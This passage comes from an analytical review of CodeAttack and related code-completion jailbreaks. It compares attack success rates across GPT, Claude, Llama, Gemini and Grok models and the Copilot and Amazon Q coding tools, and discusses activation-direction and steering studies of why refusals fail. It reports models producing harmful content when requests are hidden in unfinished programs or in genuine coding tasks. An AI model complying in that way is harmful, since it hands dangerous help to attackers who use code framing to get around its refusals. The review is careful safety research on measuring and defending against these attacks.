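GPT-4-1106: z = (0.42 − 0.32) / √[(0.32 × 0.68)/50 + (0.42 × 0.58)/50] = 0.10 / 0.096 ≈ 1.0

The changes on Claude 2 and GPT-4-1106 are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 37 percentage points for Claude 2 and from about −9 to 29 for GPT-4-1106, so the data are compatible with either a large effect or none.

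Both models' rates rose with the extra code, which is some evidence of an effect. If the two results were independent, combining them would give a z of about 2.0, roughly the conventional threshold for significance. But both models answered the same 50 requests, so a few requests that were unusually sensitive to the extra code could have raised both rates.

The independent-samples calculation is also less suitable here than a paired one, because each model received the same requests with and without the sorting code. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, recommends comparing such results question by question. That would require knowing how many requests changed from a safe answer to a harmful one and how many changed the other way, but the published totals give only the net change.

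The net changes still limit how strong the evidence can be. Claude 2 had a net gain of nine harmful answers. If nine requests changed from safe to harmful and none changed back, the evidence would be strong, because a result that one-sided would occur only once in 256 trials if changes in either direction were equally likely. If 14 changed to harmful and five changed back, a result at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. GPT-4-1106 had a net gain of five. Even in the most favourable case, with five changes to harmful and none back, the probability would be one in 16. A question-by-question analysis might therefore find a statistically significant change at the 5% level for Claude 2, but not for GPT-4-1106.

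As a control, the researchers added the same sorting code to requests in plain English. Neither model gave any harmful answers, with or without the code, so having some code in the prompt was evidently not enough to elicit them. However, zero harmful answers in 50 requests does not prove that the true rate was zero. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual error bars shrink to nothing at 0%, which wrongly suggests certainty. A true rate of about 6% would still produce no harmful answers in 50 requests one time in 20.

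The main difficulty is that both explanations predict the same result, which a larger sample would not change. Extra code makes the prompt more like programming and less like the requests in safety training. It also makes the prompt longer and the request a smaller part of it. Adding a harmless prose passage of the same length would show how much length alone contributes, but a tester would still have to vary whether the program was finished to separate the two explanations.

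Newer evidence points more clearly towards the task. In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 produced harmful content 97% of the time when the content fitted a genuine programming task and 23% of the time when the task was unrelated. We would expect this from completion priority, although a model might also take a genuine task as a legitimate reason to produce the content.

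### CodeLlama and Llama 2

With string encoding, CodeLlama 70B gave harmful answers to 93% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 40% for Llama 2 70B, a related model with much less training on code. Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning a model for a domain can make it less safe in that domain.

The gap was much smaller with the queue (93% against 90%) and the stack (82% against 70%), so the evidence for a large effect comes from the string results. The small queue gap does not show that code training was harmless, because Llama 2 already answered 90% of the requests and its rate could rise by at most 10 points.

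The more serious problem is that the two models had different safety training. "Llama 2 70B" covers both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a chat model, which Meta then trained to converse and refuse. Meta built CodeLlama from the base model rather than the chat model. It trained the base model on a trillion tokens of mostly code, then on more data that was largely Python, and only afterwards taught it to follow instructions and refuse.

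*Llama 2* describes several steps Meta used to train the Llama 2 chat model to refuse. Meta began with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers to hostile prompts. It then used reinforcement learning, with a separate model to score the safety of answers. Later rounds included proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the model directly to raise those scores. Meta also generated safer answers by putting a safety instruction before the prompt, and trained the model to give similar answers without the instruction.

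Rozière and colleagues describe a shorter process for CodeLlama. They fine-tuned it on example conversations collected for Llama 2, including answers selected by Meta's scoring models, and on about 14,000 programming problems with solutions. The conversations were meant to pass on Llama 2's safety behaviour. But they describe no PPO stage for CodeLlama itself, and training a model to imitate selected answers is different from putting it through the reinforcement learning that helped produce them.

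CodeLlama's training also differed in a way that might have made the model safer with code. Rozière and colleagues included prompts about risks specific to programming, and they tested whether the model would help to write malicious software. This differs from learning to notice a harmful question stored in a variable. They also report that longer fine-tuning tended to make the models worse at programming, because the instruction data prioritized safety. They aimed for strong programming performance without compromising safety, but a short fine-tuning stage may have left refusals less robust to unfamiliar prompts.

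The published safety benchmarks cannot settle this. They cover CodeLlama at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, but not at 70 billion, the size used in the CodeAttack experiment. At 34 billion, the instruction-following versions of CodeLlama and Llama 2 both produced almost no toxic text, so CodeLlama's safety training had some effect at that size. But the benchmarks measured truthfulness, toxicity and bias, and a model can do well on all three while still answering a harmful request written in an unusual form.

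CodeLlama's 93% therefore has at least two possible causes. More training on code could have strengthened its tendency to complete programs, or weaker safety training could have left it with fewer refusals to carry over to code. A better experiment would train one copy of a chat model on harmless code and another on the same amount of harmless prose, then compare how often each refuses harmful requests written as code and as prose. If only the code-trained copy became less safe, and only when completing programs, that would be much stronger evidence for completion priority.

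### The instruction around the code

Liang and colleagues restated the distance hypothesis for newer models in 2026, arguing that safety training fits conversation too closely and leaves code completion largely unprotected. One of their experiments shows that the code is only part of the explanation. Their prompts combine a program with a plain-language instruction. When they gave GPT-4o only the code, the success rate fell from 90% to 36%. With a reworded instruction, the rate was 72%, so the effect did not depend entirely on the exact wording.

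Distance from the safety data does not easily explain this result on its own. Without the instruction, the prompt contains less ordinary language and should be further from that data, yet it worked much less well. The English inside a program seems to matter too, since removing comments from code prompts also lowers success rates. At the least, the prompt has to indicate what the task is, and refusals can weaken for reasons that have little to do with how unusual the code looks.

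The drop fits completion priority somewhat better, because a model may not try to complete code unless the user asks it to. It also fits the idea of competing objectives, in which following an instruction outweighs staying safe. Some of the drop may come from misunderstandings, since a model given only code might explain it, correct it or add comments instead of completing it.

The remaining 36% does not isolate the code's contribution either. That would require testing four versions of each request: in plain English and in code, each with and without the instruction. Ren and colleagues also placed a short request to complete the program before the code in all their comparisons of functions, lists and languages. Those comparisons therefore show which kinds of code weakened refusals when a model was asked to finish a program, but not how the same code would have affected refusals without that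 request.

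## Results on later models and on coding assistants

Ren and colleagues tested models from 2023, and two later studies tried the same kind of prompt on newer ones. Liang and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, and Wu and colleagues tested four from late 2025. On most of these models, the 2024 template fails for a large majority of requests. Both studies also found other code prompts that succeed much more often on the same models, so the improvement may not extend far beyond the template.

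### The 2024 template on newer models

Liang and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and 70 from HarmBench, ten from each of its seven topics. The table shows the attack success rate for CodeAttack on each set.

| Model | AdvBench (50 requests) | HarmBench (70 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5 chat | 6% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 17% |
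| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 4% (corrected) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 23% |
| Average | 28% | 20% |

The paper reports that 0.43% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers on HarmBench were harmful. That is impossible with 70 requests, since a single harmful answer would be 1.43%. The paper's printed average is correct only if the figure is 4.29%, or three harmful answers in 70, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

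The new rates look much lower than those from 2024, when the most effective encoding for each model succeeded at least 80% of the time. The size of the drop depends on the encoding used, which Liang and colleagues do not name in their description of the setup. GPT-4-1106 had given harmful answers to 12% of the requests stored as strings and 81% of those stored as stacks. GPT-4o's 36% would be a large improvement if its requests were stored as stacks, but a worse result if they were stored as strings.

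The improvement is clearer for GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4. Their AdvBench rates of 6% and 4% are lower than those of any GPT-4 or Claude model in the original experiment with any encoding. The Llama results show no such sign of improvement. Llama 2 70B's rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the three encodings, and the rates for both newer Llama models fall within that range.

The two experiments also used different judges. The earlier one had GPT-4 score answers on a five-point scale, while Liang and colleagues had GPT-5 chat score them from 1 to 10. Both counted only the top score as a success. When Liang and colleagues compared several judges with four human experts on 300 sample answers, GPT-5 chat agreed with the experts 90% of the time on average, and the older five-point method 87%. Judges with similar accuracy can still produce different success rates if one tends to miss harmful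 answers and the other tends to mark harmless ones as harmful. The choice of scale could also change the success rate, because an answer with one vague step might earn 5 out of 5 but only 9 out of 10.

GPT-5 chat was both the judge and one of the eight models tested, so it graded its own answers. If it missed the harm in a request when answering, it might miss it again when grading, which would make its 6% rate too low. It could detect harm in its own answers, since under a different attack it gave the top harm score to its answers for 96% of the requests. But it may still have graded borderline answers too leniently. Having a second judge grade GPT-5 chat's answers would show whether it did.

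Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-4o, which was not among their four test models, to judge answers to JailbreakBench requests. CodeAttack succeeded 0.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.3% on GPT-5.2, 7% on Gemini 3 Pro and 11% on Grok 4.1. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier, gave similar rates of 0.8%, 5.7%, 7.3% and 15.3%. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and set it to the minimum on Gemini 3 Pro, so it is unlikely to explain the low rates.

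They ran CodeAttack in Python, C++ and Go, which had produced very different results on Claude 2. The published rates look like averages of three runs of 100 requests each, presumably one per language. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only two harmful answers in 300, and at most 2% in any one language. Claude 2 had given harmful answers to 74% of requests in Go.

### Resisting a template and recognizing harm

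Liang and colleagues tested an adaptive code-completion method on the same eight models and 50 AdvBench requests. Its average success rate was 96% with up to five attempts, compared with 28% for CodeAttack. The extra attempts explain only part of this gap, since the method succeeded on 75.5% of first attempts.

Fixed prompts can also succeed. Another fixed template from 2024, which also disguises requests as code, had an average success rate of 85% in the same experiment. It succeeded 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 4% for CodeAttack. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap on newer models. This template succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 71% on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 3.3% and 7% for CodeAttack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more resistant to both, with rates of 12% for this template and 0.7% for CodeAttack.

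The cooking assistant from earlier shows how a model can improve on one form without learning the general rule. Suppose its developer notices the missing allergy warnings in Python lists and trains it on lists that include them. The assistant might then add warnings to Python lists but still leave them out of recipes in a spreadsheet. If the developer tested only lists, the problem would appear to be solved.

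Something like this may have happened with CodeAttack, which researchers published with its code in 2024. Developers could have added similar prompts to their safety training or built filters to detect the template's fixed wording. Liang and colleagues suggest that simple rules can easily catch fixed structures. Models may also have become better at refusing harmful requests in general, which would lower success rates for many kinds of prompt. The published rates are not enough to separate these causes without details of each model's safety training and filters.

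The high rates for other code prompts are evidence against reading the retests as a sign that newer models now check any request in a program as carefully as a request in prose. They do not show that every code prompt works. Testing whether refusals generalize would require giving a model the same requests in plain language and in several code formats that its developers had not seen. If the model refused equally often in all of them, that would be good evidence that its refusals depend on the request and not on the format.

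The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also appears outside code. *aiXamine* (2026) tested models on two groups of fixed jailbreaks and on the adaptive method PAIR, scoring them from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 on the fixed jailbreaks but 20 on PAIR, and Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 97 but 38 on PAIR. Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on all three, and two Qwen3.5 models scored at least 98. A high score on fixed jailbreaks alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists adaptive ones.

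### Why the figures disagree

Reported results for the same model and attack can differ widely. For Llama 3.1 70B, Liang and colleagues report 62% on AdvBench and 34% on HarmBench, while *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a value of 0.688 on JailbreakBench, which is easy to read as 69%. Sampling error, the choice of requests and the definition of success all contribute to these differences.

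Sampling error is large with 50 requests. GPT-4o's 36% on AdvBench means 18 harmful answers. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simplest formula when samples are small:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.36 and n = 50, the interval is about 24% to 50%. It is about 2% to 16% for GPT-5 chat, which gave three harmful answers, and about 1% to 13% for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave two, so the data give no reason to rank either model above the other. Even the 18-point gap between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 is not quite statistically significant when we treat the results as independent samples (z ≈ 1.8).

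The difference between 62% and 34% is too large to attribute easily to chance (z ≈ 3.1). The most likely reason is the choice of requests, because Liang and colleagues used the same attack, model and judge for both benchmarks. Their HarmBench sample gives equal weight to seven topics, while AdvBench has a different mix, and a model may refuse some topics more firmly than others.

GPT-4o's rate was also much lower on HarmBench than on AdvBench, at 11% instead of 36%, but the rates for GPT-5 chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro were higher, so HarmBench is not consistently harder for an attacker. The increase for GPT-5 chat, from 6% to 17%, is only just significant, and the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro is not significant. The order of the models still depends partly on the requests, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower rate than GPT-4o on AdvBench and a higher one on HarmBench.

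The 69% measures something else. In their main text, Chua and colleagues call it an attack success rate, but their appendix defines it as an average harm score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

normalized score = (mean score − 1) / 4

The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, so a mean of 3.75 rescales to 0.6875, which rounds to 0.688. This figure supports the appendix's definition, because a share of 100 requests would have at most two decimal places.

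A score of 0.688 could come from 100 answers if about 69 earned a 5 and the rest earned a 1. It could also come from 75 answers that earned a 4 and 25 that earned a 3, and none of those would count as a success under the strict rule that Ren and colleagues used. The share of top scores can't exceed the normalized score, because the lowest possible score for an answer is 1. We can conclude only that Llama 3.1 70B's strict success rate on these prompts was at most about 69%, which is compatible with both 62% and 34%.

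Chua and colleagues' scores are more useful for comparing models within their own study. CodeAttack scored 0.350 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.688 on the 70B version, and 0.417 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.632 on the 72B version. The researchers attribute the larger models' higher scores to a better understanding of adversarial prompts. This fits the earlier evidence that some weaker models seem safe because they misread the task. But on an attack that uses nested fictional scenes, the score fell from 0.637 on the smaller Qwen model to 0.208 on the larger one.

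Most of these tests also record one answer per request at a temperature of 0, whereas many people use models with some randomness. Nguyen and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of a set of unchanged harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8. They counted a request as a failure if a language-model judge found any of its responses harmful, and the failure rate reached 50%. That figure does not apply to CodeAttack because the models and requests were different, but a 4% rate from single answers should not be treated as an upper limit on the failure rate over many conversations.

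### GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q

Code completion began as a feature of programming tools, and many people use it there rather than in a chat window. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the commercial products GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

A chat model replies to a message, while a completion tool works inside the editor and suggests what might come next in a file. For example, it might suggest the missing steps of a bread recipe in a half-written program about baking. Cheng and colleagues describe four stages in which the tool collects context, prepares and checks the input, has a model draft a suggestion, and ranks, formats and filters the result before the programmer sees it.

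Several features of coding assistants make safety harder. Copilot draws on the file's name, all the code in the file and code from other files in the project, so the relevant text may be spread across them. The input is mostly code, while most safety training and checking is designed for prose. Suggestions also have to appear quickly enough to help someone who is typing, which leaves little time for checks. According to Cheng and colleagues, the tools relied mainly on detecting sensitive words.

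The researchers had GPT-4 write 80 requests that broke OpenAI's usage policy, 20 in each of four categories: illegal content, hate speech, pornography and other harmful content. They ran each request five times and used GPT-4 as the judge. With the most effective method for each tool, Copilot produced harmful content 99.4% of the time and Amazon Q 46.3%. The same method succeeded 68.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, 23.8% on GPT-4 and 36.5% on GPT-4o.

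The difference between Copilot and GPT-4o may come from the completion setting or from the model behind Copilot. Cheng and colleagues list that model as a fine-tuned version of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, and it may have had less refusal training than the chat models. Their comparison also gives no rate for the same requests in plain language, so we cannot tell whether putting the requests in code weakened Copilot's refusals or whether they were already weak. Testing the same model in both a chat window and a completion tool would separate the two explanations.

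Cheng and colleagues also tested the CodeAttack prompts, which succeeded 40% of the time on Copilot and 1.3% on Amazon Q, compared with 56.3% on GPT-3.5, 25% on GPT-4 and 40% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is close to the 36% that Liang and colleagues later found for a newer version of that model, although the requests and judges were different. The completion tools could not fill in a whole program at once, so Cheng and colleagues had them complete its parts in sequence. Amazon Q's low rate may therefore reflect trouble with the task more than caution.

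Other results suggest that comprehension matters. When the researchers used a more elaborate program, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 41.3% on Copilot and from 46.3% to 22.3% on Amazon Q. They concluded that simpler models struggle with complicated prompts, while more advanced models are at least as vulnerable to them as to simple ones. GPT-4o fits this account, as its rate rose slightly from 36.5% to 41.3%, but GPT-4 does not, as its rate fell from 23.8% to 16.3%.

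The programming language had a large effect on Amazon Q, whose figure rose from 46.3% in Python to 71.3% in Go. Copilot stayed near 99%, which left almost no room for an increase. The increase for Amazon Q is too large to attribute to chance, even if we count each of the 80 requests only once. It resembles the effect on Claude 2, and Cheng and colleagues likewise point to the smaller amount of Go in training data, though they had no access to Amazon's data to check this.

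The categories in the test set affect the averages too. Amazon Q did much better on pornography than on the other three categories, often stopping its suggestions early, so its overall rate would change with a different mix of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that some requests in jailbreak tests are not really harmful. In an earlier study's category on political activities, for example, success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed to show a serious weakness, but some of the requests were innocuous. A test set written by a language model from a list of prohibited uses needs a similar check, because a request can break a company's policy without being harmful.

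Cheng and colleagues tested the versions of Copilot and Amazon Q that were current in 2024. They found that both widely available products had weak protection at the time, but the results may not apply to current versions.

### Coding agents and the newest models

Coding agents can do more than completion tools, since they can read a project's files, run a program and revise it until it works. The CodeAttack template succeeded only 3.3% of the time on GPT-5.2. In Wu and colleagues' other tests, the same model produced harmful content 97% of the time for a genuine programming task and 23% of the time for an unrelated one.

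A made-up task with no real tool behind it gave an intermediate rate of 43%. The context mattered much less for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rates were 98%, 94% and 73% for the genuine, made-up and unrelated tasks. The effect of letting a model act as an agent varied by model. Over three genuine tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rate was 88% when it received everything in one prompt and 92% as an agent, while Grok 4.1's fell from 97% to 74%. Wu and colleagues selected these tasks because the tasks exposed this failure, and they state that the results do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary work.

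The newest models in these CodeAttack retests are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Wu and colleagues recorded cases of harmful output during programming tasks in later models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but individual cases do not give a success rate. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, describes evaluations of malicious use of coding agents, which differs from embedding a harmful question in a program.

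Broader tests suggest that some of the newest models are very good at resisting harmful requests disguised by fixed methods. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), roughly 50,000 such attempts per model produced 80 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 from Claude Fable 5. Progress against persuasion was less steady. A single persuasive prompt succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, but 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1.

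Resistance to jailbreaks also differs between developers' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack that worked half the time would not meet this definition, so a model with no universal jailbreaks found may still fail to refuse reliably. Both studies concern jailbreaks in general, so neither can replace a test that poses the same harmful questions in prose and in unfinished code.

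## What the model represents while it completes the program

Attack success rates cannot show whether a model missed the harm in a program or detected it and completed the program anyway. Researchers can look for the difference in the activations of models whose weights anyone can download. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. The available measurements suggest that CodeAttack prompts produce very little of the internal signal that normally accompanies a harmful request, but it is less certain that the models therefore fail to recognize the harm.

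### How researchers find a direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction that separates two kinds of prompt, researchers run examples of both through the model, average the activations for each kind at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

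v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1.

Suppose a cooking assistant answers questions about bread but declines questions about soup, and its activations contain only two numbers. Two soup questions produce (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4). Two bread questions produce (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average (2, 0). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

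The projection of an activation measures how far it lies along the direction. We calculate it by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The average soup question scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the average bread question scores 1.2. A new question with the activation (2.5, 0.5) would score 1.9, so on this measure it would look like a question about bread.

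Two activations can have the same projection and still be very different. The point (6, −3) also scores 1.2, although it is as far from the bread average as the soup average is. Whatever makes that question unusual lies in a direction the projection doesn't measure.

A projection also cannot show whether the direction affects what the model does. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 5v to the bread average gives (5, 4), the soup average. If the assistant then declined to discuss bread, that would be evidence that the direction influences its refusals.

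### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Researchers identified a refusal direction in 2024, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes their results. Removing the direction from a model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later researchers often assumed that the direction also measured harmfulness.

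Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a distinct harmfulness direction. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that a chat format adds. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model answered lay near those it refused. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests it answered lay near the harmless ones it answered.

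Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions had different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake bread, the expected answer is "No". Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

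One reader of the researchers' online post pointed out that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. If so, steering a model along it might produce "No" by making negative words more likely, whatever the model represents about harm. The change to "Certainly" is more convincing, because a general push towards refusal would have made that answer less likely.

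The refusal and harmfulness directions both vary with the type of request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a different direction for each, although steering along them had similar effects. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk. A direction averaged over many ordinary requests may therefore be a poor measure for an unusual one.

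### CodeAttack prompts lie near harmless ones

Chua and colleagues measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed them from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations, then measured prompts from three attacks that had succeeded: one that gives the model a persona, the rewriting method PAIR, and CodeAttack. The table summarizes the activations before the model began its answer.

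| Prompts | Harmfulness in Llama | Refusal in Llama | Both directions in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | High | High | High |
| Harmless requests | Low | Low | Low |
| Persona attack | High | Suppressed | Moderate to high |
| PAIR | Negative | Active | Moderate to high |
| CodeAttack | Near harmless | Near harmless | Near harmless |

In Llama, the persona attack suppressed refusal without removing the sign of harm, as would be expected if a model detects harm and answers anyway. PAIR instead pushed the harmfulness projection below that of harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions.

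CodeAttack prompts activated neither direction. Their harmfulness projection stayed near zero throughout Llama's layers, so the result does not depend on the choice of layer 27 for the main comparison. CodeAttack prompts also overlapped with harmless ones in Qwen.

The other two attacks differed less clearly in Qwen, where both produced moderate to high projections on both directions. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about PAIR, because elsewhere it reports a negative harmfulness projection in both models.

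The simplest explanation for the CodeAttack result is that the model does not recognize the request as harmful, so its refusal training does not take effect. This would explain why the model does not refuse a request it understands well enough to answer. Requests the model cannot read are a different case. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) used requests written in ciphers to test classifiers that look for harm in Llama 3.1's activations. The classifiers performed near chance, which the paper attributes to the model's inability to read the ciphers.

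Chua and colleagues plotted only successful attacks, so prompts that the models misread are unlikely to have affected the result much. But this choice also makes the low refusal projection less informative, because it excludes the prompts that the model refused, which are the most likely to have a high refusal projection. The low harmfulness projection is more informative, because the persona prompts also succeeded and still had a high harmfulness projection in Llama.

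A high projection onto the refusal direction did not guarantee a refusal. PAIR prompts activated this direction in Llama and still got harmful answers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found something similar in the output of a code model fine-tuned on harmful examples. For 32 requests, the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a stock refusal, yet 22 of its responses went on to provide harmful content.

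Chua and colleagues computed their directions from natural-language requests, so a harmful program could differ from a harmless one in some other direction. This is the largest uncertainty. The researchers suggest including attacks such as CodeAttack when computing the directions.

Some evidence suggests that one direction can miss harm that another method finds. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. The classifier detected PAIR prompts well, whereas Chua and colleagues' harmfulness direction scored them below harmless prompts in Llama. The classifier still missed some harmful requests in a test that also included ReNeLLM, which places requests in tasks such as code completion. Because the two studies used different models, these results do not establish what a classifier would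 find for CodeAttack in Llama or Qwen.

The result may also depend on which token is measured. The last token of the instruction comes at the end of the request in a plain question, but in a program it may be a bracket or part of an unrelated line of code, long after the variable that holds the request. A sign of harm could appear where the model combines the stored words but be weak by the end of the program.

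The published comparison uses ordinary harmless prompts, so it cannot show whether code lowers the projection of every request by a similar amount. A better control would put harmless requests in the same programs. If "how to bake bread" and a harmful question had the same projection in identical programs, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not separate them along this direction. Even a small, consistent gap would mean that some information about harm remains.

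### The signal during the answer

A model that misses the harm in a prompt might still detect it while writing the answer. To test this, Chua and colleagues computed two more directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. The harmfulness direction separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and the refusal direction separates refusals from harmful answers. During successful persona and PAIR attacks, projections on both directions rose to the levels seen in other harmful answers, so the models' activations contained a sign of harm even though the models kept writing.

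The paper gives two conflicting accounts of CodeAttack. In the main analysis and the appendix, CodeAttack answers form a group separate from harmless ones, with moderate activation, which Chua and colleagues describe as partial recognition of the harm. When discussing their training method, however, they report that CodeAttack stays grouped with harmless text during the answer in both models, and in their limitations section they say the models treat the attack as fully benign at both stages.

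The difference could be a matter of degree, since a moderate projection is higher than that of harmless text but much lower than that of an openly harmful answer. The choice of tokens might also contribute. For the main plot, the researchers measured each group of answers at the token where its signal peaked. To compute the directions and train the models, they used an average over 32 tokens, which would dilute a brief peak. The paper does not reconcile the two accounts.

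The results on refusal during the answer are also hard to reconcile. The main plot shows weak activation for CodeAttack at layer 27 in Llama, while the appendix shows negative projections from layer 24 onwards. The plots use different measures, which may explain the difference.

When the answer is code, the first 32 tokens are also a questionable place to test whether the model detects harm in what it writes. A model that completes the bread program may use them for the function that recovers the request, before it writes anything about flour or yeast. A harmful answer could begin with the same kind of harmless code. Measuring the tokens that fill the list of steps would be a better test.

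### Refused and answered programs

Liang and colleagues used harmless code as the control, which avoids one of the problems with using ordinary prompts. They used their own completion method, not CodeAttack, to collect 50 harmful programs that Llama-3-8B answered and 50 that it refused. They also had another model write 50 programs with harmless requests. From layer 16 onwards, the refused programs formed a separate group, while the answered harmful programs overlapped with the harmless ones.

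The researchers then computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average for harmless programs from the average for refused programs. The refused programs had positive projections onto this direction that increased in later layers, and the harmless programs had negative ones. The harmful programs that the model answered stayed close to the harmless programs. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-70B, with 27 refused programs and 50 in each of the other groups.

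Part of this result follows from the method. With a direction computed in this way, the refused average must score higher than the harmless average, and the gap between their scores equals the distance between them:

μ_refused · v − μ_harmless · v = ‖μ_refused − μ_harmless‖

In the cooking example, the gap is 6.2 − 1.2 = 5, the length of the original difference. The scores of the answered harmful programs are not fixed in this way, but we should expect them to be low on a direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones, because the researchers chose programs that the model had answered.

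Liang and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the input, which adds to the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt group by whether the model refuses. Harmful programs that the model answered could therefore lie near harmless ones it answered, even if it had detected the harm at an earlier token. The projections are consistent with the model not refusing, but they do not support Liang and colleagues' further conclusion that it failed to distinguish malicious intent.

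We also do not know why the model refused some programs and answered others. The refused programs may have used more explicit wording or covered topics that the model refuses more firmly. Comparing several programs that contain the same request would make it easier to isolate the effect of the code.

Steering provides stronger evidence because it tests whether changing the activations changes the output. Liang and colleagues computed a new direction from the refused and answered harmful programs. Steering with this direction made the model refuse some programs it had previously answered, and stronger steering produced more refusals. The effect was largest near layer 16 in the 8B model and layer 40 in the 70B model, about halfway through each. The researchers also report that steering made the model complete programs it had previously refused.

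The paper describes the direction as pointing from refusal towards successful attacks, but its formula subtracts the answered average from the refused average, so the direction points towards refusal. The increase in refusals matches the formula. The mistaken description does not undermine that result, but it makes the report of the reverse effect harder to follow.

A more serious gap is that Liang and colleagues report no steering of harmless programs. If the same change also made the model refuse to complete the bread program, that would show that the direction promotes refusal in general, and the steering results would be little evidence that it represents harm.

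A direction that detects harm well can still make a model refuse many harmless requests when used for steering. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-1.5B along a harm direction during a different kind of attack. The best settings restored refusals for 71–83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40–50% of harmless ones. When the researchers measured the same representation without changing the activations, they detected every harmful request under attack with no false alarms.

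Liang and colleagues' experiment shows that changing a model's activations can lead it to refuse one of these programs, even when the text stays the same.

### When harm is detectable but the model complies

A model can also answer a harmful request while its activations clearly distinguish that request from harmless ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fine-tuned three models used for coding on 300 harmful examples. The models then complied with 97–98% of the cybersecurity requests in HarmBench. Those requests openly asked for help with cyberattacks and were not embedded in unfinished programs.

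The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After fine-tuning, all three models had largely stopped refusing, but the AUC in their later layers stayed above 0.97, which shows that their activations still contained information about harm.

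Fine-tuning still changed the original representation, rotating the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4° across five models. The old and new directions therefore overlapped only partly (a cosine of about 0.58). The researchers trained new probes for each version of a model, so a probe could find the information even if it had moved. Measuring only the original direction could have made the loss of information look greater than it was, and Chua and colleagues' measurements of code may overstate the loss for the same reason.

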